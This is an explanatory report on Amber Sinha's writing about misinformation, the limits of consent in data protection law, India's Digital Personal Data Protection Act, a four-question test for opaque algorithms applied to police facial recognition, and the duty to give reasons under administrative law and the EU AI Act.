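# Amber Sinha on algorithmic accountability and AI governance in India

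## Sinha's career, The Networked Public and the case against consent

Amber Sinha is an Indian lawyer and researcher who writes on privacy, digital identity and artificial intelligence. Much of his work concerns algorithmic accountability, meaning that whoever uses an automated system must justify its decisions, and others must have the means to challenge them. He studied law and humanities at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru and worked as a corporate lawyer before moving into public policy at the Centre for Internet and Society, a non-profit research organisation in the same city whose work includes privacy and internet governance. He was its executive director until June 2022. From 2022 to 2024 he was a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, where he worked on making opaque algorithms understandable. He is also a contributing editor at Tech Policy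 Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. He now leads European Digital Rights, a Brussels network of digital rights groups, which announced in May 2025 that he would take over late that year (*Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha*, 2025).

### The Networked Public

Sinha's first book, *The Networked Public* (2019), examines what part citizens can play in a democracy when misinformation so easily shapes their view of politics. In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann raised a similar worry that ordinary citizens had neither the time nor the knowledge to judge public affairs, and the philosopher John Dewey defended the public. Sinha starts from Dewey's side, according to Sourbh Bhadane's reader review on Goodreads. He grants that the public is often irrational, but holds that people respond to misinformation when it fits biases they already have, so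 a remedy has to address those biases. His publisher, Rupa, summarises the book as claiming that mob violence and the spreading of fake news are "symptoms of deeper social malaise" and products of the technology that people use.

Sinha's writing on WhatsApp expands on the second half of that claim. Facebook uses an algorithm to choose what each user sees, whereas WhatsApp lists messages newest first and users must forward them to each group or person themselves. In *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy* (2024), a series on that year's Indian general election, Sinha argued that this makes it laborious to spread a message nationally but easy to mobilise people locally. Members of a WhatsApp group tend to hold similar beliefs because the group forms around something they share, such as a family, a housing block or a political loyalty. This strengthens confirmation bias, the habit of reading new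 information as support for what one already thinks. Members also seldom question the messages because they come from people they know. In an interview about the 2019 election, Sinha told Bot Populi that using rumour to turn local prejudice into violence "is achieved in surprisingly easy ways".

This is why he treats gullibility as a symptom. Refuting one rumour does not remove the prejudice that made it believable or the group that spread it. There were also few ways to refute rumours. Until September 2018, WhatsApp gave Indian users no way to report misinformation. It then appointed a single grievance officer for the whole country, whom users could email only with a digital signature.

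Political parties can overcome WhatsApp's limits with enough people. Sinha relies on an investigation by the news outlet Rest of World, which found that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) ran at least 5 million WhatsApp groups and could use them to send a message across India in 12 minutes. In Mandi, a small northern town, the party's groups ranged from the national level down to the individual polling booth, with others for farmers, doctors, traders and women. A BJP member even ran a group about keeping the town clean.

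In one of the book's Indian examples, according to Bhadane, Sinha describes how lax handling of electoral data helps political consultants profile voters. He added in the Bot Populi interview that, by some reports, the 2019 campaigns used data from individual polling booths and electricity bills to decide whom to message. Election law barely regulated these practices. A voluntary code that internet companies presented to the Election Commission in March 2019 brought parties' and candidates' social media advertising under the spending rules, but it largely didn't cover unpaid or loosely attached supporters. Such supporters are an important part of campaigns. In a survey from the 2014 election, only 19% of those who campaigned for the BJP were party members.

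This is good evidence of reach and organisation, but much weaker evidence that the messages changed votes. Sinha seems to know this, since Bhadane was surprised by how sceptical the book is about political targeting. Bhadane also wanted more on how social media could matter so much when fewer than 40% of people in India were online. Sinha's own answer was that social media has become the main source of information for those who are online. It appears in the abstract of a 2019 lecture that CIS published as *The Phantom Public*, the title of one of Lippmann's books.

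### Why consent fails

In January 2016, three years before the book, Sinha and Scott Mason published *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy* at CIS. They attacked a similar picture of the well-informed individual in data protection law. Their target was notice and consent, the rule that an organisation may use personal data once it has told the person of the use and the person has agreed. The rule descends from a 1973 report by a US government committee on computerised records, which set out five principles of fair practice. Consent was meant to work alongside substantive duties, such as keeping data accurate. Fred Cate, an American law professor whom Sinha and Mason follow closely, argues that legislators kept the procedure but let the duties weaken, until privacy law was reduced to notifying people and asking them to agree.

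Most people do not read the notices, which seems fairly sensible in light of the critique. About 11% of the world's population speaks English, yet most online notices have no version in the local language. Phone screens are small, and some wearable devices have almost no screen. The request for consent also arrives when people are trying to open an app, so they see the notice as an obstacle. The mere presence of a notice can also mislead people. Joseph Turow, a communication scholar, and his colleagues found that consumers who see the words "privacy policy" assume that the website will not share their information.

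People who do read the notices may not understand them. Sinha and Mason cite a review of 23 corporate notices, most of which required about three years of university education to understand on a first reading. Studies of shorter formats, such as tables and labels, found only an insignificant improvement in comprehension, and simple descriptions of complicated practices tend to be inaccurate.

None of that evidence came from India, but Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy supplied some in *Disclosures in privacy policies*. They tested 155 students, in classrooms at five universities in and around New Delhi, on the March 2018 policies of Google, Flipkart, Paytm, WhatsApp and Uber. Each student received a printed copy of one policy, chosen at random, and answered ten questions about it. The average score was 5.3 out of 10, ranging from 4.6 for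 WhatsApp's policy to 5.9 for Uber's. About 76% correctly answered the question on data collection, and 68% the one on sharing data with the government. Students had far more trouble with terms such as "third party" and "affiliate".

These were educated English speakers with the text in front of them and a reason to read it, so 5.3 probably overstates what an ordinary user takes in. English speakers make up only 10 to 15% of India's population, and only Google, of the five companies, offered its policy in another language. Uber's policy had the worst readability score of the five (16.44, where *Reader's Digest* gets about 65), yet its readers did best, which should lower confidence in readability formulas like those behind the review of 23 notices. Bailey and colleagues found that readers scored lowest on policies that were long or left many terms unspecified. They conclude, more hopefully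 than Sinha and Mason, that companies should draft better notices and that consent will then work better.

The critique is strongest when it concerns uses of data that nobody has thought of yet, because better drafting cannot describe them. It depends on purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose it stated when it collected it. Sinha returned to the rule in July 2016, in an article for the Digital Policy Portal that the Centre for Internet and Society (2016) also posted. Followed strictly, the rule requires an organisation to collect only relevant data, seek fresh consent if the purpose changes, and destroy the data once it has served its purpose.

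Large-scale data analysis works the other way round. Analysts keep as much data as they can, merge datasets from different sources and look for unexpected correlations, and much of the value lies in these later uses. So a company often does not know how it will use data when it collects it. It can state a vague purpose, such as "to improve the user experience", which excludes almost nothing. It can state a narrow purpose and later break its word. Or it can ask every user for fresh consent to each new use, which produces more notices that people will not read. European privacy regulators proposed reviewing case by case whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, given the context, the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards. That may well be an improvement, but it takes the decision away from the person who consented.

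Combining data makes the choice harder still. Facts that seem harmless one at a time can together reveal something sensitive, which Daniel Solove, another American law professor, calls the aggregation effect. Suppose a pharmacy knows that a customer has started to buy folic acid, a taxi app knows about her regular trips to a hospital, and a clothes shop knows that she has moved up a size. She may not mind what any one company knows, but a data broker who merges the records can infer a pregnancy she has told nobody about. Each of her decisions was reasonable when she made it, but the harm came from the merger, which none of the notices described and which she had no way to weigh in advance.

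In theory, anyone can refuse data collection by not using a service. Sinha and Mason argue that this is less and less of a real choice because so much of ordinary life runs online, and because card payments and other people's posts disclose things about people who have shared nothing themselves. Refusal can also look suspicious. They cite an essay by Janet Vertesi about opting out of data collection, whose title includes the phrase "Made Me Look Like a Criminal". The choice is also usually all or nothing, since the user must accept the whole notice or go without the service.

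Translation, better drafting and a visible "reject" button would ease three of the four failures to some degree. The fourth would remain, because even a lawyer with time to read the terms carefully could not foresee how the data would later be used.

Sinha and Mason go further and call consent counter-productive. They argue that once a company has obtained agreement, it can do nearly as it likes with the data, so the notice protects the company more than the user. Focusing on the moment of collection also distracts from how firms later store, analyse and sell the data. Enforcing consent rules may itself require surveillance. The privacy advocate Simon Davies pointed out that a proper audit of the European rule on website cookies could mean processing more data than the unregulated traffic had involved. This last point is speculation about enforcement and is the weakest part of the case.

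### What would take its place

The January critique ends with a one-sentence proposal that lawmakers consider a risk-based approach, which would look at the actual threats from sharing data. Sinha's July article is more careful and is the better guide to what he wanted.

Sinha first considers regulating harmful uses of data instead of its collection. Under Cate's version, the law would ban uses that are always harmful, leave harmless ones alone and require consent only for sensitive cases in between. Regulators would then need an agreed list of harms. One research project he discusses divides harms into tangible ones, such as injury or lost earnings; intangible ones, such as discrimination or damage to reputation; and harms to society, such as a loss of trust. Sinha sees merit in this and wants far more use of risk assessments. But Cate assumes that merely holding data does people little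 damage. Sinha warns that if the law adopted that assumption, governments and companies could gather everything on the excuse that it might be useful one day. He therefore wants harm-based rules in addition to controls on collection.

He looks more favourably on a test that the legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins developed from European law. The test is whether an organisation has a legitimate interest in using the data, after weighing the harm to the person and to society. The sensitivity of the data depends on its context, and consent is only one consideration among several. Federico Ferretti had criticised legitimate interests as a vague idea that leaves people unsure how others may use their data. Sinha blames the vagueness on a lack of agreement about how to apply the test, and accepts that organisations would need clearer instructions. That answer seems too quick, because the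 company that wants the data would apply the test first and could interpret anything vague in its own favour.

The main objection to the case against consent is that consent, however feeble, is the last control people have. Davies observed that many privacy advocates refuse to call consent broken because that could mean "giving ground to the data vultures". In *The Consent Regime under DPDPA, 2023*, published by Law and Other Things, Indian law student Divyanshi Sonkeria accepts most of the case against consent but still calls it the most substantial safeguard an average user has. The objection has force against the January critique, which offers very little in place of consent, but less against the July article, which keeps the controls on collection. The remaining disagreement is about institutions, because a person can, at least sometimes, refuse consent without anybody's help, while a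 rule about risk protects people only as well as the regulator enforces it.

### Consent in Indian law

India had no general data protection statute when Sinha and Mason wrote, but rules under the Information Technology Act 2000 already required companies to obtain consent and observe purpose limitation. It was also unsettled whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. In 2015 the Attorney General had disputed that they did while defending Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

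The Supreme Court settled that question in August 2017. In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* it held that privacy is a fundamental right and inseparable from liberty, and that the state may restrict it only as far as a legitimate aim requires, a test known as proportionality. The government appointed a committee under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, to draft a law, and the committee kept consent at the centre. Its 2018 draft bill required consent to be free, informed, specific, clear and open to withdrawal, with a stricter standard for sensitive data. A 2019 bill and a 2021 version followed, but the minister responsible withdrew the latter in August 2022. A shorter bill became the Digital Personal Data Protection Act on 11 August 2023.

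The Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by a clear affirmative action. A company must explain in plain language what it wants the data for, and how to withdraw consent or complain. In a dispute, the company must prove that it obtained consent properly. The Act drops the stricter standard for sensitive data, so it treats a person's caste or medical history like any other personal data. It also excludes data that people have made public themselves, which matters now that developers train AI models on such data.

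Sinha and Mason wrote seven years before the Act, but their argument largely still applies. Plain language should help with comprehension, but it doesn't reduce the number of notices. The Law and Other Things explainer cites an estimate that a person who read every privacy policy they encountered would spend 244 hours a year on it. Consent tied to a specific purpose restates purpose limitation without solving the problem of reuse. The Act also counts any purpose as lawful unless some law forbids it, so a company has a very wide choice of purposes to name. The Act introduces the consent manager, a registered company through which users can give, review and withdraw their consents in one place. This might reduce the burden on users, but it is close to the "gateway intermediary" that Davies had warned would itself collect an overwhelming amount of data.

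In a more recent survey, Athar, Gosain and colleagues (2025) also found a gap between caring about privacy and acting on it. For *Nobody should control the end user*, they questioned 428 Indians in May and June 2024. About 82% said they were privacy-conscious about their browsing history, but that concern often did not lead them to reject cookies. Nearly half had trouble finding or using the "reject" option on cookie banners. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, emails to universities and their own contacts, so the sample leans towards educated people who are comfortable online and probably understates the difficulty of rejecting cookies.

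Consent also matters less when the state processes data. Public bodies can process data without consent to provide subsidies, meet legal obligations or respond to medical emergencies, and the central government can exempt any state agency from the Act on grounds such as sovereignty, public order or security. Sonkeria objects that the government need not show any connection between the exempt activity and the stated ground, which is hard to reconcile with the proportionality test in *Puttaswamy*. Athar and colleagues asked their respondents about ten clauses that favour the authorities. Respondents were relatively accepting of those on national security and least accepting of one that discourages lawsuits against the government.

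In late 2026 most of this is not yet in force. The government issued detailed rules in 2025 and is bringing the Act into force in stages, with the substantive provisions due by May 2027. A new Data Protection Board will hear complaints and impose penalties. The central government appoints both the Board's members and the committee that recommends them. In India, relying on a regulator's view of risk instead of a user's consent would mean relying on this Board. Petitions against the Act are pending before the Supreme Court, and one of the main complaints is that the Board lacks independence.

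## Four questions for deciding when an algorithm is too opaque to use

A regulator that relies on rules about risk rather than people's consent has to know which systems are risky. Sinha and his colleagues at CIS worked on that problem between 2018 and 2020, starting by identifying where Indian organisations were using AI.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India*, a January 2018 study by Paul, Hickok, Sinha and one other author, identified 14 hospitals that used AI, mostly for diagnosis and patient monitoring, and 44 companies developing it. Developers had little guidance on when or how to explain a system's output. Doctors who relied on faulty output bore the liability.

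Bank customers mostly encountered AI through chatbots. In *AI in Banking and Finance*, Goudarzi, Hickok and Sinha thought AI's role in financial decisions such as lending was arguably more significant, but they found less documentation of it. Lenders' software could work out a credit score from a person's spending, family history and phone data. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*, which Sinha edited, Basu and Hickok (2018) found that most government uses were still to come. Delhi Police, however, was already combining emergency calls with satellite images to predict where crime would occur.

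One rule for all of these would be too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the police. The policy agenda *AI in India* (Sinha, Hickok and Basu, 2018) suggested three tests for how closely to regulate a system. The first was whether it models human behaviour, so predictive policing needs more oversight than weather forecasting. The second was how much harm an error would do, since a robot soldier that shoots a civilian is worse than software that plans a student's lessons badly. The third was who uses it, since use by police officers calls for more caution than use by farmers reading weather alerts. Each test took up a single sentence, and the examples were a little careless. *AI in India* listed traffic congestion as a "natural" phenomenon, although it consists of people driving.

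### From three tests to four questions

Radhakrishnan and Sinha (2020), in *Towards Algorithmic Transparency*, turned the tests into four questions. CIS published this brief in June 2020 with funding from Google and Facebook. A "yes" to any of the questions means that the system needs to be more transparent:

1. Is there a wide gap between the system's main user and the person it affects?
2. Is the system trying to model or predict human behaviour?
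3. Is harm to people either likely or severe?
4. Is there no reliable means of "retrospective adequation", Sinha's term for a human's independent check of a machine's decision after it is made?

The same software can affect its user in one case and other people in another. If a company uses software to learn from reviews whether customers like its products, and the software misreads them, the company bears the consequences of its own choice. If a university uses the same software to assess application essays, mistakes harm the applicants, who had no part in choosing it. Radhakrishnan and Sinha would largely leave the company alone and regulate the university. The 2018 agenda had singled out state agents, but this version also covers private lenders and employers.

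They then complicate the question with smartphone apps that detect pests on cotton. Farmers both use these apps and suffer if the apps are wrong, so there is no gap between the users and the people affected. But Indian farmers mostly lack the money, lawyers and political organisation to pursue a complaint, and the authors want evaluators to consider how much power a user has. In 2018 farmers had been the example of users whose situation required less caution, so this looks like a change of mind. The change is sensible, though it replaces a simple question about who uses the system with a much harder one about how much power they have.

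The authors ask about human behaviour because predictions about people tend to become decisions about them, and because such models often classify a person by the group they seem to belong to. Their example is a welfare system in the American state of Indiana, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied. It was designed to cut costs by moving people off benefits, not to model behaviour, but the authors include it because in practice it profiled poor people as a category. On that reading, the question covers almost any system that leads to decisions about people.

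The evaluator has to consider the likelihood and severity of harm separately. An aircraft autopilot rarely fails, but a failure could kill everyone on board. The authors insist on this because people who defend risky systems often point to the low odds of an accident. Where there is no good evidence about harm, the authors want stricter regulation until there is. For tools aimed at the poor, they also borrow a test from Eubanks, which asks whether people would tolerate the tool if it were aimed at anyone else.

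### What a human check requires

Two properties of machine learning make its decisions hard to check. A model is inscrutable if people can inspect all of it but cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, because it contains too many complicated rules. It is non-intuitive if people can follow a rule but cannot explain why the relationship behind it holds. Radhakrishnan and Sinha take this distinction from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who built on work by Jenna Burrell.

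Their example is a model for predicting complications in pneumonia patients, which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues studied. Patients who also had asthma did better than others in the data, so the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The correlation was real, but it arose because people with asthma watch their breathing and notice pneumonia sooner, and because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them faster. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who badly needed care.

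Anyone can read the asthma rule, but it is non-intuitive because it makes no sense until a doctor supplies the missing fact about treatment. If the same pattern were encoded in the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network, the model would also be inscrutable, and the doctor might never learn that there was a rule to question.

Retrospective adequation is a way round both problems because the reviewer needs only enough information about the model and the data to assess the case herself by ordinary human methods, not a full understanding of how the model works. Radhakrishnan and Sinha give the example of software that flags hate speech. A moderator can read the post, apply the legal rules and consider the context, so it hardly matters why the software flagged it. A loan officer who sees only a credit score has no comparable material to assess. They accept that many opaque systems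 may offer no such check.

The example is slightly too favorable to content moderation, which both of the brief's funders carry out. Moderators review only the posts that the software flags, so they don't catch the ones it misses.

The authors contrast their standard with the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They read that right as mainly requiring an organisation to reveal the general logic of an automated system that uses personal data. A rejected borrower might learn that the system weighs income and past repayments, yet still have no way to show that it treated her unfairly. Lawyers have disputed whether the GDPR contains such a right. Basu and Hickok thought the label mattered less than whether people could use the information to challenge a decision.

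The contrast has narrowed since 2020. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated credit check, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. But a GDPR explanation still goes to the person affected, while retrospective adequation is designed for a supervisor, who may well work for the organisation that made the decision. The standard for retrospective adequation comes from administrative law, where public bodies must record reasons for their decisions.

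### Audits and prohibition

Radhakrishnan and Sinha strongly recommend auditing every system in use, whatever the answers to the four questions. An auditor typically feeds a system different inputs and compares the outputs, without seeing inside. They consider this kind of audit necessary but insufficient. In one study they cite, researchers found that visiting certain web pages changed the adverts Google displayed, although Google's ad settings page showed no sign of profiling. The researchers could not tell from outside the system what had caused the difference. Companies can also obstruct auditors by claiming trade secrets.

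The authors would prohibit an opaque system when three conditions all hold: somebody has to make decisions based on its predictions, there is no clear evidence that an adequately transparent version is possible, and no reliable human check exists. Earlier in the brief they are stricter, suggesting that a "yes" to even one question could justify limiting or banning a system until evidence of adequate transparency appears. The narrower rule, from their closing recommendations, is easier to defend because it allows an opaque system whose decisions people can properly check.

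They also rank the ways of making a system transparent. A developer who can use only one should build a model that people can understand from the start, rather than try to explain an opaque model afterwards. They prefer this because it makes developers think about harm before they build anything.

### Police facial recognition in India

Radhakrishnan and Sinha did not apply their questions to facial recognition, so the answers here are this report's own. The facts come mainly from Sinha's (2024) survey for Tech Policy Press, *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India*.

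Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored measurements. To unlock a phone, it compares one face with one record. Police usually want to identify someone unknown, which means searching a whole database, and each extra comparison is another chance of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches a face with one in every 100,000 other people. A search of 10 million faces would then produce about 100 false matches. Operators can require a closer resemblance, but the software will then miss more of the people it should find.

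In June 2019 India's National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for a national system that every police station could search, with photographs drawn from passport, prison and other government databases. The original plan would also have linked it to CCTV cameras across the country. After civil society groups objected, the Bureau said the system would not connect to cameras, but the revised tender added images and videos from crime scenes as a source. Police forces in Hyderabad, Chennai, Delhi and elsewhere had their own projects. Basu and Hickok described in 2018 an app that Punjab Police already had, which let an officer photograph a suspect and receive any matching criminal record within minutes.

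A police stop in Hyderabad shows the gap between the people who use a technology and the people it affects. In May 2021, two officers stopped SQ Masood and his father-in-law on a scooter in a mostly Muslim neighbourhood, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Facial Recognition Is Out of Control in India*. The officers told the men to take off their masks and photographed their faces with a tablet. Masood had no part in choosing the technology and little chance to refuse.

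Whether the software models human behaviour is less clear. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because matching a face to a name doesn't predict what the person will do, but on the broad reading applied to the Indiana system it does, because police will act on the match. A force that combined face matching with crime prediction would be modelling behaviour on either reading.

Harm is likely and severe enough to count. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. That test is old and used a different product, so it is poor evidence of how accurate Indian systems are now, but it illustrates how police may come to treat an innocent person as a suspect.

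Correct matches can also do harm. Sinha warns that police can identify people at rallies, which may deter others from protesting. Police may also extend the technology beyond its original purpose. The Caravan's *Dangers of facial recognition technology in Indian policing* recounts that when a digital rights group asked Delhi Police for the legal basis of its system, the force cited a 2018 court judgment about tracing missing children. It also cites a finding by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, that Muslims' share of the population in Delhi's over-policed areas is above the city average, so errors there would fall disproportionately on them.

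The answer on human review depends on how police use the software. A hate-speech moderator can review the whole post, but an officer has only two photographs, which the software paired because the faces look alike. He can confirm the resemblance, but to tell whether they show the same person he needs evidence the software did not supply, such as fingerprints, a witness or an alibi. A detective searching for a match to one crime-scene image has time to look for that evidence, but an officer receiving live alerts from a camera in a crowd probably doesn't.

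Under the narrower rule, a regulator would prohibit live scanning unless someone could show that an adequately transparent version was possible. The regulator could permit searches of still images if police had to find independent evidence before acting on a match and an outsider audited the system.

Sinha made a more basic objection in 2024, that no Indian law authorised police facial recognition. The Supreme Court's privacy ruling in *Puttaswamy* requires a law before the state can restrict privacy. The Bureau claimed that cabinet approval was enough, but such approval is not legislation. The four questions don't address this objection because they only determine how transparent a system must be. Even a transparent, accurate and well-audited system could help police track protesters, so a regulator would still have to ask whether the police should have it at all.

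### Objections to the four questions

A single "yes" is a low bar. Credit scoring and diagnostic software both get one on the first question, because lenders use credit scores on borrowers and doctors use the software on patients. So does nearly everything in the CIS sector studies that affects anyone other than its user. The authors can reply that a "yes" only raises the demand for transparency and that prohibition requires much more, but they don't say how much each "yes" should raise that demand, or whether three should raise it more than one. In the 2018 agenda, Sinha and colleagues suggested levels of transparency that depend on how critical the system's function is, the potential harm, the sensitivity of the data and who is using it. Adding such a scale to the four questions would partly fix this problem.

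Radhakrishnan and Sinha also assume that developers must trade accuracy for interpretability. Computer scientists dispute this, and the pneumonia study is evidence against it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and his colleagues built a model whose workings doctors could read, and it predicted about as accurately as the opaque methods they compared it with. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that this is common when data consist of meaningful categories, such as age or income. If she is right, the case for prohibiting opaque models is stronger in areas such as lending, because a ban would reduce accuracy only slightly. Her argument applies much less to facial recognition, where the raw data are pixels.

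The most damaging evidence concerns how well people check the software's results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software listed similar faces, and participants had to decide whether any of them belonged to the person they were looking for. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adults and more than 60% of the time with children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

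Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Still, these doctors could read the case themselves and were free to ignore the recommendations, which is close to what retrospective adequation requires.

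The best reply is that Radhakrishnan and Sinha ask for a *reliable* check, and an official who approves whatever the software suggests does not provide one. On this view, the studies mean that regulators should answer the question about human review "yes, there is no reliable means" far more often, not that the question is wrong. The weakness of this reply is that Radhakrishnan and Sinha never say how to measure reliability. A regulator could measure it much as Qazi and colleagues did, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

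Some reviewers would do well. In the passport study, specialist facial examiners beat both the students and the ordinary officers by 20 percentage points. But a police force would have to train such examiners and wait for their answers, so it would lose much of the speed that made the software attractive.

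## The duty to give reasons, applied to algorithms

The human check that Radhakrishnan and Sinha wanted comes from administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers. Sinha developed the idea in three essays that the Mozilla Foundation published in February 2024. He argues that courts have long made secretive institutions explain themselves, so AI regulators do not have to invent their own standards of transparency.

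### Officials and machines

Sinha opens the series, in *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency I*, by comparing people who hand decisions to a machine with a legislature that hands power to an agency. Agencies can be as opaque as software. They deliberately keep some information secret, their work is often technical, and they sometimes publish documents that outsiders cannot understand.

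Sinha draws four questions for any transparency rule from this history. The first is why anyone wants the information. He thinks transparency is partly good in itself, so he starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. If transparency were only a means to other goals, whoever asks for information would have to prove each time that disclosure would help.

The second question is what to disclose. Freedom of information laws mostly cover documents that already exist, which Sinha calls the laziest approach. A duty to give reasons requires officials to write something new. The third question is when to disclose. An agency might publish an impact assessment before it acts, answer a request afterwards, or tell people about surveillance only once it has ended. The last question is who will read the disclosure, since a financial report that suits an auditor is of little use to most citizens.

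The analogy works less well for the software itself, which cannot exercise judgement or answer for it as an official can. *Automated Administration* (2022), a chapter published by India's Centre for Law and Policy Research, argues that software deciding alone would break the rule against fettering discretion, which requires an official who holds a power to use it herself and consider each case on its merits. Software therefore resembles a rulebook more than a junior official, and the duty to explain stays with whoever relies on it. This helps Sinha's case, because nobody can escape that duty by blaming the software.

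### Four grounds for giving reasons

English judges were slow to require reasons. Sinha retells the story of an army officer who had to decide cases as governor of a Caribbean island. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, advised him never to explain himself, because "your judgment will probably be right, but your reasons will certainly be wrong". Courts now imply a duty to give reasons where fairness requires it, for example because of what is at stake or because a decision looks aberrant.

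In the second essay for the Mozilla Foundation, Sinha finds four grounds for the duty in the case law. Officials decide more accurately when they have to set out their reasons. Courts can hardly review a decision given without reasons. Reasons give the public some confidence that officials apply the law consistently. A person also deserves to know why the state made a decision about her, even if knowing would not change the result.

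These grounds for giving reasons require different things of software. An explanation can improve accuracy only if it reaches the official before she decides, and it can help a court only if it concerns the particular case. Public confidence depends more on evidence about many decisions, which an audit can supply. Respect for the affected person requires an explanation that person can understand, so a table of statistical weights might satisfy an expert witness and still be inadequate.

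Sinha's design requirement depends on the type of model. Decision trees, linear regression and similar methods allow ante-hoc explanations because developers built the model to be understood. A public body can use its contract to require documentation of these explanations before the system goes into use. Even then, the public body must show how the general rule applied to the individual.

Models that people cannot readily follow need post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces. A request or a dispute can trigger these. "Post-hoc" means after the developers have built the model, so an official could still see the explanation before making a decision. Where even these explanations are inadequate, Sinha wants the system to flag the input data, the type of model and the likely factors, so that a person can verify the result independently.

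### Speaking orders in India

Sinha uses the Indian term "speaking order", meaning a decision that records its reasons, but he relies mainly on English cases. Indian cases suit his argument better. *Automated Administration* notes that India has no general duty to give reasons either, but cites two Supreme Court judgments that require them in some circumstances.

In *Gurdial Singh Fijji v State of Punjab* (1979), a selection committee had passed over a civil servant for promotion and recorded that he was "not found suitable". The court held that this was a conclusion, not a reason, because a reason has to connect the material before the decision-maker with the result. In *Kranti Associates v Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), the court said that Indian law tended towards recording reasons even for administrative decisions when they harm someone, and that "rubber-stamp reasons" are not enough. A program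 that returns only the word "ineligible" also produces a conclusion without a reason.

In practice, however, Indian authorities often use software in ways that limit officials' judgment in individual cases. A 2020 amendment to the income tax law provides for software to examine draft assessments "with a view to reduce the scope of discretion". When election officials used software to find duplicate voters in Telangana, they reportedly removed 3 million names. *Automated Administration* argues that, given the numbers and the timetable, no one could have considered each case properly.

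### Accurate but irrelevant

A public body can give clear reasons for a decision and still act unlawfully if they are the wrong reasons. Sinha's example is the English case about the two ten-year-old boys who murdered two-year-old James Bulger in 1993. The Home Secretary decided that the boys should serve at least 15 years, taking into account public petitions that demanded a long sentence. The House of Lords overturned his decision in 1997. The petitions were worthless as evidence of public opinion. More fundamentally, a minister setting such a term was doing a judge's job and had to ignore public clamour about the case.

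A statute can make some considerations compulsory and leave others to the official's choice. Courts decide whether a consideration is relevant, but they usually let the official decide how much weight it gets. This division is hard to apply to machine learning, where the weights largely determine the result. A model could include a compulsory factor but give it almost no weight, and still appear to comply. Sinha describes the distinction but doesn't address this difficulty.

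Under his design requirement, the system must show its considerations in a form people can understand, and someone who knows the field must be able to reject the irrelevant ones. He cites a method by the computer scientist Carlos Guestrin and colleagues. It makes small changes to one input, such as deleting words from a text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. In one test, a model that sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity was highly accurate on posts held back for testing, but the method showed that the model relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion.

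This is a good way to catch a model that will fail on new data, but it doesn't show whether the factors the model uses are legally relevant. In a hypothetical example adapted from *Automated Administration*, a health insurance scheme's fraud software learns that people with a certain disability make more false claims. Even though the pattern might still hold next year, the scheme could not treat a claimant's disability as evidence that she was lying.

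Sinha also asks for some causal connection between predictors and decisions, but the legal test is slightly different. A factor is relevant if the rules governing the decision make it so. Owning a car matters to a ration application because the rules exclude car owners, whatever else owning a car causes or predicts. Accuracy tests can't show which factors are permissible, so someone has to read the statute and decide, preferably before developers train the model.

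### Private firms and the EU AI Act

Administrative law does not normally bind a private bank. In his third essay for the Mozilla Foundation, Sinha looks to the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to risk and covers companies as well as governments. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. Sinha compares this requirement to the duty to give reasons, and thinks it entitles a user to an explanation of both a single result and the whole model.

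Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they rely on it too much, and override it. Sinha approves of defining oversight by what it must achieve, because computer scientists disagree about what "interpretable" means. He would hold overseers to the standard for officials, which requires them to apply their own minds and look for anything lost when a person's situation was turned into data.

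Sinha writes "if the proposal were to become law", so he was evidently working from a draft. That draft called the organisation operating the system a "user". The final Act, published in July 2024, calls it a "deployer", which makes it clearer that the term does not mean the person affected by the decision. Article 13 helps a bank interpret a credit score it bought from a developer but gives the rejected borrower nothing, so it is closer to a requirement for an instruction manual than to a duty to give reasons.

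Article 86, which was not in the Commission's original proposal, comes closer. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear explanation. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. The deployer only has to explain on request, whereas a speaking order must include its reasons.

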